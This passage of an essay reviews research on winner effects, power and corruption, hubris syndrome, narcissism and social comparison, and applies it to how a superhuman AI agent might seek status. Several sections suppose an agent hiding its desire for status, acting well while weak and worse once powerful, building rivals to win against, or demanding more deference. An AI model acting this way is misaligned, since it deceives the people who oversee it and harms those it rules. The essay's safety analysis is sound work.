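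The difference was 0.43 outside the laboratory, mostly in sport, and only 0.08 inside it. The larger figure is harder to interpret because real matches are mostly won by the better players, who may also differ in other ways. In laboratories, experimenters usually decide who wins. Researchers outside the laboratory also tended to take the first sample earlier, and studies that did so found bigger differences. A 2006 analysis of only 12 comparisons found the opposite pattern, 0.38 in the laboratory and 0.05 in sport, so neither pattern is a firm basis for conclusions.

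Other experiments haven't settled the matter:

- *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* reports on 156 people. Testosterone rose by just under 2 per cent in clear winners, by about 1 per cent in clear losers, and fell by 3 per cent in narrow winners. All of these changes were small enough to be chance.
- In *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, it rose in men who won alone and fell in men who won as a team.
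- In *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity*, a study of 36 men, it rose in the losers and not in the winners. *Threat perception and familiarity moderate the androgen response to competition in women*, which was smaller still, also found a rise only in losers.

A single win in a laboratory therefore has little effect on human testosterone that researchers can reliably detect. People could still have a winner effect that works through another mechanism, as the killifish do.

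### Fifty wins in a row

In 1997, the biologist Lee Dugatkin published a model in which every animal has an estimate of its own fighting strength, and attacks if that estimate is high enough compared with its opponent's. Each win multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1, n wins in a row multiply the estimate by 1.1ⁿ, so after fifty straight wins an animal rates itself about 117 times as strong as it did at the start.

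Now suppose that the animal keeps track of how often it expects to win, as a number p between 0 and 1. Each result closes a tenth of the gap between p and what happened, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. (Many learning programs use a rule like this.) After a win, the new expectation is

p + 0.1(1 − p).

Each win closes a tenth of the gap between the animal's expected probability of winning and 1. An animal that starts at 0.5 and wins n times in a row therefore expects to win with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. After fifty wins, that is about 0.997, so further wins barely change it.

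| Wins in a row | Self-rated strength, multiplied by 1.1 each time | Expected success, closing a tenth of the gap each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.826 |
| 50 | 117 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.99999 |

Occasional losses wouldn't do much to restrain the multiplying animal. Suppose a win multiplies its estimate by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. An animal that wins half its fights slowly loses confidence, because a win and a loss together multiply its estimate by 0.99. But if it wins more than about 53 per cent of the time, its estimate will grow without limit in the long run. Forty wins and ten losses multiply the estimate by about 16. An animal that closes gaps and wins the same 80 per cent of its fights will end up expecting to win about 80 per cent of them.

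The same fifty wins make one agent escalate and another level off, depending on each agent's update rule. Programmers could choose that rule directly, or unknowingly by choosing the training that produces it.

Both rules are about what the agent believes, though, and an agent whose confidence has stopped growing may still enjoy its thousandth win as much as its first. It would then keep picking contests at a steady rate. Applying the multiplying rule to how much the agent values winning would be much worse. After fifty wins, the next one would matter to it 117 times as much as the first did, while its concern for people would stay the same.

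A designer might try to prevent this by rewarding the agent only for wins it didn't expect. After fifty wins, the reward for the next would be about half a per cent of the reward for the first. But the agent would then have a reason to look for contests it might lose, and because people couldn't offer it any, it might have to build a rival.

Inflated self-ratings would do the least damage in contests with people, which the agent would win anyway. They would be more dangerous where it could still be wrong, such as in a fight with another AI or a forecast of what its own rule would lead to. (In human leaders, people call this hubris.)

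The effect of repeated wins seems to level off in real animals, though there is little evidence. In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, male olive fruit flies that had won twice fought more fiercely than inexperienced ones, but about as fiercely as flies that had won once. Two wins are a very short streak, however. Lan and Hsu (2011), in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, forced killifish to win or lose a fight, and a month later gave them another win or loss. The second result had more influence on the fish that had lost the first time. Earley, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, suggest that animals with a low opinion of their own ability adjust more to new information. This partly fits the gap-closing rule, under which an animal that expects to lose should be affected most by a win but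 less by another defeat.

### Giving people power over others

Psychologists have often studied power by asking people to imagine having it or to recall a time when they did. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, and imagined power may not work like real power. Some well-known findings have also failed to hold up, most famously the idea that adopting an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and makes people feel powerful. *Winners, losers, and posers* tested such poses on people who had just won or lost a contest and found no overall effect on testosterone, the stress hormone cortisol, feelings of power or risk-taking.

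Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, randomly made 162 of 478 Swiss business students leaders and gave them power over real money. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss, and some could also take an extra 150 at a cost of 180. The choices were anonymous, and the followers could do nothing about them.

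About 39 per cent of the leaders with one follower and no further option took money at the follower's expense. The figure was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the further option, and 78 per cent with both.

That's a large effect, but it could have occurred without power changing anyone's character. When three followers shared a loss of 60 points, each lost only 20. The further option also tripled what a leader could gain, and someone who wouldn't go against his scruples for 50 points may still do so for 150.

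The second experiment, with 168 leaders and fifteen rounds, was better at showing change over time. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, then told them that only 3 per cent had chosen the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 leaders got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those whose power was unchanged never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who had gained power.

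Bendahan and colleagues also estimated how likely a leader was to be selfish in all five rounds of a stage. For leaders who gained power, the estimate rose from 20 to 25 per cent after they gained followers, and then to 39 per cent with the lucrative option, while it stayed at about 14 per cent for the others. The first rise could have been chance, and the second was larger, so temptation may explain much of this result too.

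Power increased selfishness more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. But the researchers measured testosterone rather than altering it, so the cause could be something correlated with it. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty were less selfish at first, but power increased their selfishness about as much as it did other leaders'. This suggests that an agent's behavior while it is weak may be a poor guide to how it will behave once it has power.

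*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that giving people more power increased their helpfulness more than giving them more status did, in contrast to findings that power makes people worse.

### Leaders who could lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders harm their own groups. *Dominance and Prestige*, which Maner co-wrote, describes them in detail. Some participants led a group and were told that nobody could replace them, some led a group whose roles might change, and others had the same authority as everyone else. A questionnaire measured how much each person wanted authority, with items such as "I like to give orders and get things going." The experimenter then mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task.

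Most leaders did what was good for the group, except those who badly wanted authority and could lose their position. In a puzzle-building task, these leaders tended to put the skilled member in charge of the stopwatch. When there were too many people, they sent the skilled member away and kept an inept one. They also kept useful clues to themselves. Leaders who wanted authority just as much did none of this when their position was safe, and even those who could lose their position stopped when their group was competing with another group.

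Mead and Maner found similar behaviour in later experiments, reporting in *On keeping your enemies close* that dominant leaders want to be near subordinates who threaten them. In one experiment, these leaders placed a skilled subordinate's chair about 5 inches away when their position was insecure, compared with about 25 inches in a group of equals. Instability also provokes competition in much simpler animals. Geniole and Carre (2018) report that juvenile hormone, which has some effects like those of testosterone, rises in European paper wasps when researchers remove the queen, leaving her position open.

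Secure leaders can still do harm. Maner and Mead's secure leaders had nothing to gain from wasting their best worker. The leaders in the Swiss experiments were just as secure, because nobody could demote them or even find out who they were, but most of them still took the money when the temptation was large enough. Security removes the motive of holding on to a position, but it doesn't remove greed.

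### Whether people ever have enough status

A human-like status drive would be much less worrying if it faded once the agent had enough, but the evidence from people suggests it may not. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) state their finding in their title, *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*. *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020) found that people of higher social class in several countries wanted wealth and status more. In two of its experiments, participants who were made to feel higher-class than others also expressed a stronger desire for both.

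People with little status may say they don't want more because they don't expect to get it. If so, the experiments are better evidence that low-status people give up than that high-status people come to want more. Such a finding would hardly apply to a superhuman agent, which would have no reason to give up. Comparing higher with lower status also can't rule out that people at the very top are satisfied with the status they have.

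Anderson and Hildreth had already found that people want to be ahead of others, not just respected. For *Striving for superiority* (2016), they gave 226 students false ratings from their group. Students told they had a 6 out of 7 felt somewhat better if the others had averaged 4 than if the others had also averaged 6, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4. In a survey of 715 people, respondents also preferred to outrank others even if that meant less respect for everybody, themselves included, so people seem to treat respect itself as a positional good.

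People also put more effort into keeping status than into gaining it, according to research cited in *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, a study of Yelp reviewers. An agent that wanted no more status might therefore still do a lot to defend what it had.

In humans, other people slow the loop down. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, ran five studies with 1,811 people and found that those who seem to crave status get less of it, mainly because they come across as selfish. The effect was small among real coworkers (standardised effects of −0.12 and −0.14). An artificial agent could avoid it by hiding its desire for status, or by settling for being feared rather than respected.

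### Whether an unbeatable agent would be milder or worse

Maner and Mead's results suggest that an agent nobody could depose would be milder than one that feared losing power, since it would have no reason to undermine talented people or stop them from making friends. But the winner effect and the research on status motives suggest that the secure agent would be worse, because each victory would make it more confident or more eager to win again.

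Both could be right, because they are about different kinds of harm. A secure agent might leave possible rivals alone and still demand more and more deference from everyone. I expect security to reduce pre-emptive attacks, but it seems a poor reason to expect general kindness, given what secure leaders did in Switzerland. The evidence that winning increases the desire for status is also weaker than it looks, because the animal experiments measure fighting rather than that desire, and much of the human evidence is self-reported.

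Even an agent that had no rival AIs and knew it was unbeatable might be unsure of people's respect. In an experiment by Fast and colleagues (2012), people who had power but low status chose more demeaning tasks for their partners than other participants did. An agent that wanted admiration but ruled people who despised it would be in much the same position, and winning more contests wouldn't earn it their respect.

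To separate the effects of winning from those of security, researchers could give some participants a long run of wins and others a mixed record, guarantee half of each group their rank, and then measure how much each participant would pay for more deference. None of these experiments did that. This experiment would be fairly easy to run with artificial agents, whose programmers can also rerun the same fifty wins with a different update rule.

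## Clinical and case studies of hubris and narcissism

The experiments gave people a little power for a short time. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be prime minister for ten years, so to learn what that much power does to a person, they have to study the few who have had it. David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary in the 1970s, thinks such power damages some of them.

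### Hubris syndrome

Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson set out this idea in *Hubris Syndrome: An Acquired Personality Disorder?* (2009). They listed fourteen signs, including a disproportionate concern with image, a messianic way of talking, contempt for advice, and incompetence that comes from being too self-assured to bother with details. Seven of the signs are also signs of narcissistic personality disorder, and two more come from the antisocial and histrionic disorders. The other five were new, and describe a leader who may treat the nation's interests as identical to his own, call himself "we", feel certain that history or God will vindicate him, act restlessly and recklessly, or be so sure a plan is morally right that he ignores whether it will work. Cairns (2024), *Húbris, antiga e moderna*, includes the full list with notes on its origins.

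A diagnosis requires at least three of the fourteen signs, including at least one of the five new ones. This definition is loose, since 280 different sets of three signs qualify, and four leaders could all have the syndrome without any two of them sharing a sign.

Owen and Davidson reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and judged that one president, George W. Bush, and four prime ministers had hubris syndrome. The Independent names the four as Lloyd George, Chamberlain, Thatcher and Blair. Eighteen presidents and about as many prime ministers served in that time, so the rates are roughly one in eighteen and one in five. Owen doesn't apply the diagnosis to anyone with an existing mental illness, so the American figure doesn't mean that only one president was arrogant.

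In an interview with The Psychologist, Owen describes hubris syndrome as an acquired change in people whose personalities had been normal. He thinks it becomes more likely the more power they have and the longer they hold it. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), he also said it tends to fade as they lose power. If he is right, the remedy is to remove them from power, which nobody could do to a superhuman agent.

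The evidence that leaders recover after leaving office is thin, though. Several of the signs, such as neglecting the details of policy and confusing oneself with the country, can appear only in office. These behaviours could therefore stop when a politician retires, even if his attitude stays the same. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, supports the diagnosis but knows of no study that has followed such leaders systematically. He says anecdotes suggest that their lack of self-criticism often persists.

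It is also hard to show that power causes the change rather than revealing contempt that was already there. Selten argues that most of these leaders must have functioned well beforehand, because openly contemptuous people struggle to win elections. But a candidate who despises voters has a strong reason to hide it, and a prime minister with a large majority has much less reason to. If power changed an artificial agent in this way, that would be a reason to limit how much power it got and for how long, whereas if the trait was already there but hidden, programmers would have some chance of finding it before the agent gained power.

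Some of the proposed mechanisms would not apply to a machine. In *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), Trevor Robbins hypothesizes that the chronic stress of leadership depletes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, which impairs decision-making in people with certain temperaments. An agent without those chemicals would not have this problem, though it could still have a winner effect.

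### Counting "we" and "I"

Leaders rarely agree to a psychiatric examination, but their public speech is available to study. Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, analysed the spoken language of Thatcher and Blair, who supposedly had the syndrome, and of John Major, who supposedly didn't. Owen was a co-author.

The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how unpredictable each speaker's language was. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the words, where p is the probability of each word. Someone who only said "yes" would have an entropy of zero, and someone who said "yes" and "no" equally often would have one bit per word. The researchers expected reckless leaders to become less predictable. Entropy fluctuated in all three prime ministers, but it rose consistently in Thatcher and Blair during their supposedly hubristic periods. According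 to the Maudsley Philosophy Group's *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2013), Thatcher's hubris first appeared in the celebrations after the Falklands War. It then subsided, possibly because of her deputy William Whitelaw, and returned after he resigned.

Throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair also had a higher ratio of "we" to "I" than Major ever had. This looks more like a lasting difference between the speakers than a symptom that two of them acquired. Blair also said "I" and "me" more as the years went by, which ought to lower the ratio. With only three speakers, any difference in their parties, majorities or personal style could produce the same result.

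*The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and colleagues, 2022) was a larger test. It used 454 short replies and interventions by four prime ministers in parliament, which speechwriters probably hadn't prepared. Hungarian speakers often drop the pronoun and show the person only in the verb ending, so the researchers counted verb endings as well as pronouns. The table gives "we" forms as a percentage of all "we" and "I" forms.

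| Prime minister and term | Pronouns | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42 | 32 |
| Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 31 | 32 |
| Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23 | 30 |
| Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54 | 45 |
| Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 38 | 36 |
| Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57 | 46 |
| Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54 | 40 |

Both men who served more than one term said "we" more in their second term. This fits an acquired change better than the British result does, although the data for Gyurcsány's first term include only 26 pronouns. Magyari and colleagues read the rise as a sign of growing hubris, but they had no separate measure of hubris. A prime minister in his second term has a government's record to defend, and he would naturally say "we" when defending it.

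### Objections to the diagnosis

In 1964 an American magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president, and more than a thousand who had never examined him said no. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. The American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to diagnose public figures they hadn't examined. Dalrymple, in *Psychiatry and the Presidency*, remarks that psychiatrists who make such judgments with certainty risk being humiliated by later events. Owen knew some of his subjects, but he had also led a rival party while Thatcher was in office.

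Hindsight affects these judgements too. In *Mental states and political decisions* (2011), Freedman, a historian of war, points out that if Thatcher's enormous gamble over the Falklands in 1982 had failed, people would still be debating her recklessness. He asks how anyone can judge when self-confidence becomes excessive or concern for image becomes disproportionate. Psychologists have no baseline either, because nobody has checked how many people in other jobs, such as taxi drivers or dentists, have three of the fourteen signs of hubris syndrome.

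The choice of cases makes this worse. Owen and Davidson picked leaders of two democracies, where colleagues, courts and voters limit what a leader can do. *The hubris syndrome* (2011), a letter in reply to Owen, recommends studying autocrats instead, because they show the behaviour in its purest form. It adds that the behaviour may have been a necessary qualification for tyrants and become a handicap only in democracies. Autocrats would be a better guide to an agent that can win every contest, but they are even less likely to agree to be interviewed. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry publication, also describes the syndrome in artists, priests and gurus. If so, the syndrome doesn't require political office, and having devoted followers may be enough to produce it.

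No diagnostic manual includes hubris syndrome. Selten wants it added, with stricter criteria that require marked grandiosity that emerged or greatly increased after the leader gained power or overwhelming success, together with irresponsibility, impulsiveness, recklessness or lack of planning. He also wants experts to follow promising young politicians over time, and to watch heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. These studies could settle whether the change comes after the power, which case histories that start from a famous downfall can't do.

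Others think "illness" is the wrong word, however good the criteria are. In *What makes “a new mental illness”?*, MacSuibhne complains of circular reasoning, in which psychiatry treats mental illnesses and mental illnesses are whatever psychiatry treats, and he urges caution about extending the label to hubris. Cairns has found no clear case in ancient Greek of anyone sincerely accusing himself of hubris. He suspects that observers and victims use the word for someone else's behaviour, and that it doesn't name an objective condition. The organisation around a leader can matter as much as his personality. In a chapter discussed in *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), Dennis Tourish argues that researchers have concentrated on the pathologies of business leaders and overlooked how companies encourage hubris.

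Owen's case histories are therefore weak evidence for a distinct disease. They are somewhat better evidence that some leaders become more contemptuous and less careful in office. That change in behavior is the part relevant to an artificial agent, whether or not it counts as a disease.

### Grandiosity, vulnerability and entitlement

Owen admitted that he and Davidson didn't know exactly how hubris syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder. Psychologists know far more about narcissism because they can study it in ordinary people, who vary a lot in how narcissistic they are without being ill.

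"Narcissism" can refer to grandiosity, vulnerability or entitlement. Grandiosity is an inflated sense of one's importance or talent, usually with much confidence and charm. Vulnerability is a touchy, insecure self-absorption, and people who have it tend to agree that slighting remarks easily hurt their feelings. Entitlement is the belief that one deserves more than others. In *The Narcissism Spectrum Model*, Krizan and Herlache (2018) put entitled self-importance at the centre of narcissism and treat grandiosity and vulnerability as the two styles in which it appears.

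Entitlement can exist without an inflated opinion of one's abilities, and a high opinion of one's abilities doesn't always lead to entitlement. A surgeon who knows he is mediocre may still push to the front of the queue at a bakery. *Psychological Entitlement* (Campbell, Bonacci and colleagues, 2004) introduced a questionnaire that measures entitlement on its own. One item asks whether respondents would deserve a place on the first lifeboat if they were on the Titanic. In one of the paper's studies, people with higher scores took more sweets that the experimenters had said were for children.

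### Admiration and rivalry

Some narcissists are delightful company at first, and others are unpleasant from the start. *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Küfner and colleagues, 2013) explains this difference with two strategies for maintaining a grandiose self-image. A person using the admiration strategy tries to be special, dreams of greatness and charms others. When it works, others respond with praise and attention, which boosts the self-image and encourages more of the same behaviour. A person using the rivalry strategy tries to be superior, belittles others and behaves aggressively. This causes conflict, which threatens the self-image and leads the person to defend it further.

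Back and colleagues tested the model in seven studies with 3,560 people. They wrote a questionnaire, which measured rivalry with items such as "I want my rivals to fail". People who scored high on one strategy tended to score high on the other, but the two were linked to different behaviour. Rivalry was linked to much more trouble in friendships and romantic relationships.

Admiration and rivalry also affect popularity differently over time. In *Behavioral Processes Underlying the Decline of Narcissists' Popularity Over Time* (2015), Leckelt, Küfner and colleagues had small groups of students meet once a week for three weeks. Students high in admiration came across as assertive, which made them popular early on. Those high in rivalry came across as arrogant and untrustworthy, and lost popularity as the others got to know them.

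Grapsas, Brummelman and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why" and "How" of Narcissism*, make status the goal. Their account goes round in a loop, and a new lawyer at a large firm might go through it like this:

1. She looks for situations in which she can gain status, so she volunteers for the famous case and avoids the dull one.
2. She watches for signs of who ranks where, such as whom the senior partner thanks.
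3. She judges whether she can raise her own standing, or whether someone is in her way.
4. If the way looks clear, she promotes herself. If a colleague seems to be blocking her, she belittles him.
5. Her colleagues react. Self-promotion tends to make her look competent, and belittling others tends to make her look hostile. Their reactions change her status, and she starts again from there.

Grapsas and colleagues assembled this account from many separate findings, so the individual steps have more support than the loop as a whole. Its difference from the 2013 model matters for a superhuman agent. An agent that wants a flattering self-image might relax once it has excellent and permanent evidence of its own ability, but one that wants standing in the eyes of others still needs them to cooperate.

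If the agent won every contest, two steps of the loop would change. At step 3, only people who sincerely thought little of the agent could stand in its way, so it should probably have more reason to charm people than to be hostile. At step 5, people like the human lawyer less and stop helping her when she belittles them, but an agent that didn't need help would lose only their admiration.

### Insults and aggression

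In *Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression* (1998), Bushman and Baumeister had students write a short essay and then gave them a verdict that supposedly came from another participant. Some read that the essay was great, others that it was one of the worst the reader had ever seen. Each student then played a game in which the winner of a round chose how loud a noise to blast at the loser. Narcissistic students who had been insulted chose the loudest blasts, and aimed them at the person who had insulted them rather than at a bystander. Self-esteem made no difference, so thinking well of oneself wasn't enough to produce the aggression.

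Kjærvik and Bushman (2021) combined 437 studies covering 123,043 people in *The Link Between Narcissism and Aggression*. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.26 with aggression and 0.23 with violence. The correlation with aggression was 0.29 when participants had been provoked and 0.12 when they had not. Grandiosity, vulnerability and entitlement were all related to aggression, and the links held for cold, planned aggression as well as for angry retaliation.

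A correlation of 0.26 means that narcissism accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in aggression between people. The figure for unprovoked aggression is more worrying here than its size suggests, because people could not keep a narcissistic agent peaceful just by not provoking it.

Du, Miller and Lynam (2022), in *The Relation Between Narcissism and Aggression*, found that the antagonistic side of narcissism, which includes entitlement and callousness, was most strongly tied to aggression. The confident, outgoing side was much less related to it. This is encouraging for a designer who wants an agent to take pride in its work, since such pride may come without the hostility.

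### Narcissists in charge of companies

Chief executives don't usually fill in questionnaires about narcissism, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) measured it indirectly in *It's All About Me*. They scored 111 chief executives of American computer companies on the size of their photographs in the annual report, their prominence in press releases, how much they said "I" in interviews, and their pay relative to the next-best-paid executive. Companies with high-scoring chief executives changed strategy more, made more and bigger acquisitions, and had more extreme results that varied more from year to year. On average, though, they performed neither better nor worse than the others.

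Chatterjee and Hambrick treat "I" as a sign of narcissism, while Garrard and colleagues treat "we" as a sign of hubris, so either pronoun can count against a leader. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) reports a correlation of almost zero between narcissism and saying "I" in more than 4,800 people. The pay gap and the photograph may be better indicators, although a board of directors also influences pay.

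Studies of American presidents are similarly mixed. A 2013 study, as summarised by the Maudsley Philosophy Group, linked grandiose narcissism to higher overall greatness and several measures of good performance, but also to bad outcomes.

Extreme results that average out are tolerable in business because an investor can own shares in fifty companies, so one chief executive's triumphs offset another's disasters. People living under a single superhuman agent couldn't spread their risk this way. If the agent were as fond of grand gestures as these executives, the average performance of many hypothetical agents wouldn't help the people who got a bad one.

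### Where the need for attention might come from

Byrnes suggests that the clinical disorder comes mainly from an unusually strong bodily reaction to someone else's attention, such as eye contact. Everything that depends on that reaction, including the pleasure of approval and the pain of criticism, would then be unusually strong too. He calls this a speculative hot take in which he has low confidence, and nobody has tested it.

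Byrnes notes that patients with narcissistic personality disorder score about the same as other people on the best-known narcissism questionnaire. One explanation is that these patients don't necessarily think they are wonderful, but feel terrible when they don't. Another is that the questionnaire is mostly about grandiosity, so it may miss patients whose narcissism is the vulnerable kind. Either way, the patients' problem seems to be how much other people's opinions matter to them, more than how highly they think of themselves.

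If Byrnes is right, narcissism would be an overly strong form of Approval Reward, the drive he hopes will make an agent honest and considerate, so a programmer couldn't just leave it out as a separate drive. Designers would have to make Approval Reward strong enough that the agent cared what people think, but weak enough that it didn't crave attention. Most people care about approval and few have narcissistic personality disorder, which suggests that such a range exists, but designers can't learn from this where the range would be in a machine.

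Upbringing may matter too. In *Origins of Narcissism in Children* (2015), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues followed 565 Dutch children aged seven to eleven and their parents. Children whose parents thought them more special and more deserving than other children became more narcissistic over the following months. Parental warmth instead predicted higher self-esteem. Genes that parents and children share could explain some of this, but would less easily explain the change over time.

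The parents' message combined a claim about what the child was like with a claim about what the child was owed. Anyone training an agent could separate the two by telling it the truth about its abilities without suggesting that it deserved special treatment for them.

People also tend to become less narcissistic with age. *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span* (Orth, Krauss and Back, 2024) combined longitudinal data on 37,247 people aged 8 to 77 and found small to moderate declines in all three kinds of narcissism it examined. Jobs, marriages and failures may reduce narcissism. An agent that never failed and never had to live with an equal would miss most of these experiences.

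### When the high opinion is correct

American psychiatrists diagnose narcissistic personality disorder when someone meets at least five of nine criteria. The first is a grandiose sense of self-importance, such as expecting others to recognise one's superiority without the achievements to match, but a superhuman agent would have the achievements. Two others, dreaming of unlimited power and believing oneself to be unique, would also be hard to call symptoms in an agent that was unique and could have that power whenever it liked. The remaining six are a need for excessive admiration, entitlement, exploiting people, lack of empathy, envy and arrogance. None of these requires a mistaken belief about one's own ability, so an agent with an accurate view of itself could still qualify on these six alone.

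Much of the modern literature on hubris is about overconfidence, which also depends on being wrong. The Greek word meant something closer to contempt. Aristotle described hubris as shaming another person for the pleasure of it, which people can do whether or not they overrate themselves. *Hubris, ancient and modern* reports Cairns's reading of Aristotle, in which people who have been lucky come to believe they are invulnerable, and this makes them fearless, pitiless and contemptuous. Telling them the truth might correct this, but it would not work on an agent that people really could not harm, because its belief that it was invulnerable to them would be true.

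The agent could still be grandiose about other things, such as its moral judgement. It might easily take its record in contests as proof that this judgement is sound, but winning every argument in front of an audience doesn't make anyone right about ethics. Better information could, in principle, correct that mistake.

Information would do much less to correct entitlement. One can check the claim "I am better at chess than you" by playing, but no number of games will settle "I deserve more than you because I am better at chess," which is also a claim about what people are owed. Training an agent to be accurate about itself would therefore leave its entitlement unchanged, and designers would have to address that separately, through what they reward.

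Selten leaves arrogance alone out of his proposed diagnosis because he thinks arrogant people do little harm unless they are also reckless. That may be true of a prime minister, whose colleagues can stop a careful plan to mistreat people if they notice it in time. A superhuman agent could be entitled, patient and well organised, which would make it more dangerous than a reckless one that kept damaging its own projects.

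Whether such an agent would react to insults with rage depends on why narcissists do. Bushman and Baumeister thought that an insult threatens a narcissist's flattering self-image. If so, an agent that was certain of its superiority would have nothing to fear from an insult. But if the anger comes from entitlement, the insult hurts because someone is refusing to show the respect the narcissist feels entitled to. Being right about its own ability would then make the agent angrier, since it would take that ability as proof that it deserved the respect.

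## Whom people compare themselves with, and whom a superhuman agent would

An agent that thinks it deserves more than others must have some others in mind. These are its reference group, the people or agents against whom it measures its own standing. People's reference groups are usually fairly small. An accountant may brood for weeks over a colleague's bigger office but not care that a stranger in Monaco has bought a yacht. What people would have to fear from a superhuman agent's desire for status would depend partly on whether they belonged to its reference group.

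### Comparing ourselves with people like us

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they do this by comparing themselves with similar people. A club tennis player learns little about her game by losing to a world champion or beating a child. The Noba textbook chapter *Social Comparison* adds that the comparison has to be about something that matters to the person, so the tennis player may not mind that her opponent is a better cook.

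Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018) combined more than sixty years of research in *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On*. Given a choice between comparing themselves with someone better off or someone worse off, unthreatened participants strongly preferred someone better off. Even participants under threat did not mostly choose someone worse off. The preference for someone better off was less clear when participants could also choose an equal.

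In 2008 the Sacramento Bee put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees there, and matched 6,411 of the replies to salary records. The email raised use of the site from 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. On the one campus where the survey asked what people had looked up, 87 per cent of the new users had checked colleagues in their own department, while only about a quarter had checked the university's high-profile employees.

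Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were "very likely" to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The email did not make those who earned more than the median any happier. Rank within the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap. These effects are modest, but they are averages that include the many people who got the email and never visited the site.

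An employee who didn't care about rank might have welcomed the news that colleagues earned more, since it suggests a raise is possible. Low earners disliked the news, so most probably minded the comparison itself, although some may just have dreaded asking for a raise. Professors may compare themselves with a wider group than other staff do. When Card and colleagues ranked them against the whole campus, those above the median did become more satisfied.

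Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the email made people slightly less likely to answer. A dummy email about top administrators' pay had much the same effect, so upsetting news about colleagues probably didn't cause the drop.

### More, or more than others

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income, which put them ahead of others. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reports mostly consistent results from France.

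Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, offered 1,552 people in Germany a similar choice between 3,000 euros a month while others had 2,000, and 4,000 while others had 6,000. The smaller income was chosen by 32.8 per cent. That is surprisingly low, because the Germans had to give up only a quarter of their income to be ahead, while the people at Harvard had to give up half. The German survey also let people say they had no preference, which may explain some of the difference.

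The answers depended on what was being compared. Only 16.4 per cent of the Germans would accept more debt to owe less than others. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead of others than chose the higher absolute level. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead in income, so the question seems to measure concern about rank, although the choices were hypothetical.

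If designers copied human motives into an agent, how much it cared about rank would therefore depend on which humans they chose to copy.

### Respect and wealth

Being ahead in money may matter less to people's happiness than being respected. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *The Local Ladder Effect*, ran four studies to compare the two. (They quote Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires.)

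In one study, 80 students from 12 groups, such as sororities, rated how much they respected each other. A student's standing, measured by these ratings, self-ratings and leadership posts, predicted well-being with a standardised effect of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for family income. A survey of 315 Americans also found that respect predicted well-being better than income and education did. In an experiment with 228 people, participants who compared themselves with people whom nobody respected reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with people whom everyone respected. Whether participants compared themselves with the very poor or the very rich had no effect on their well-being.

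The remaining study followed 116 business students from a month before they graduated until nine months afterwards. Their well-being rose or fell with the respect they got in their new workplaces. The researchers detected no further effect of the respect they had received from their classmates. We would expect this if the students had started comparing themselves with their colleagues instead of their classmates, but the analysis also controlled for their earlier well-being, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

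Anderson and colleagues emphasise people's standing in their local groups, but in their first study, income relative to the same small group of students still didn't matter for well-being. Respect may therefore matter more than how close the comparison group is. *Subjective Social Status and Well-Being* (2015) found that people's sense of their standing in nearby groups is statistically distinct from their sense of it in more distant ones, so a result about one may not apply to the other. Most of the respect ratings were also self-reports, and cheerful people may overestimate how much others respect them.

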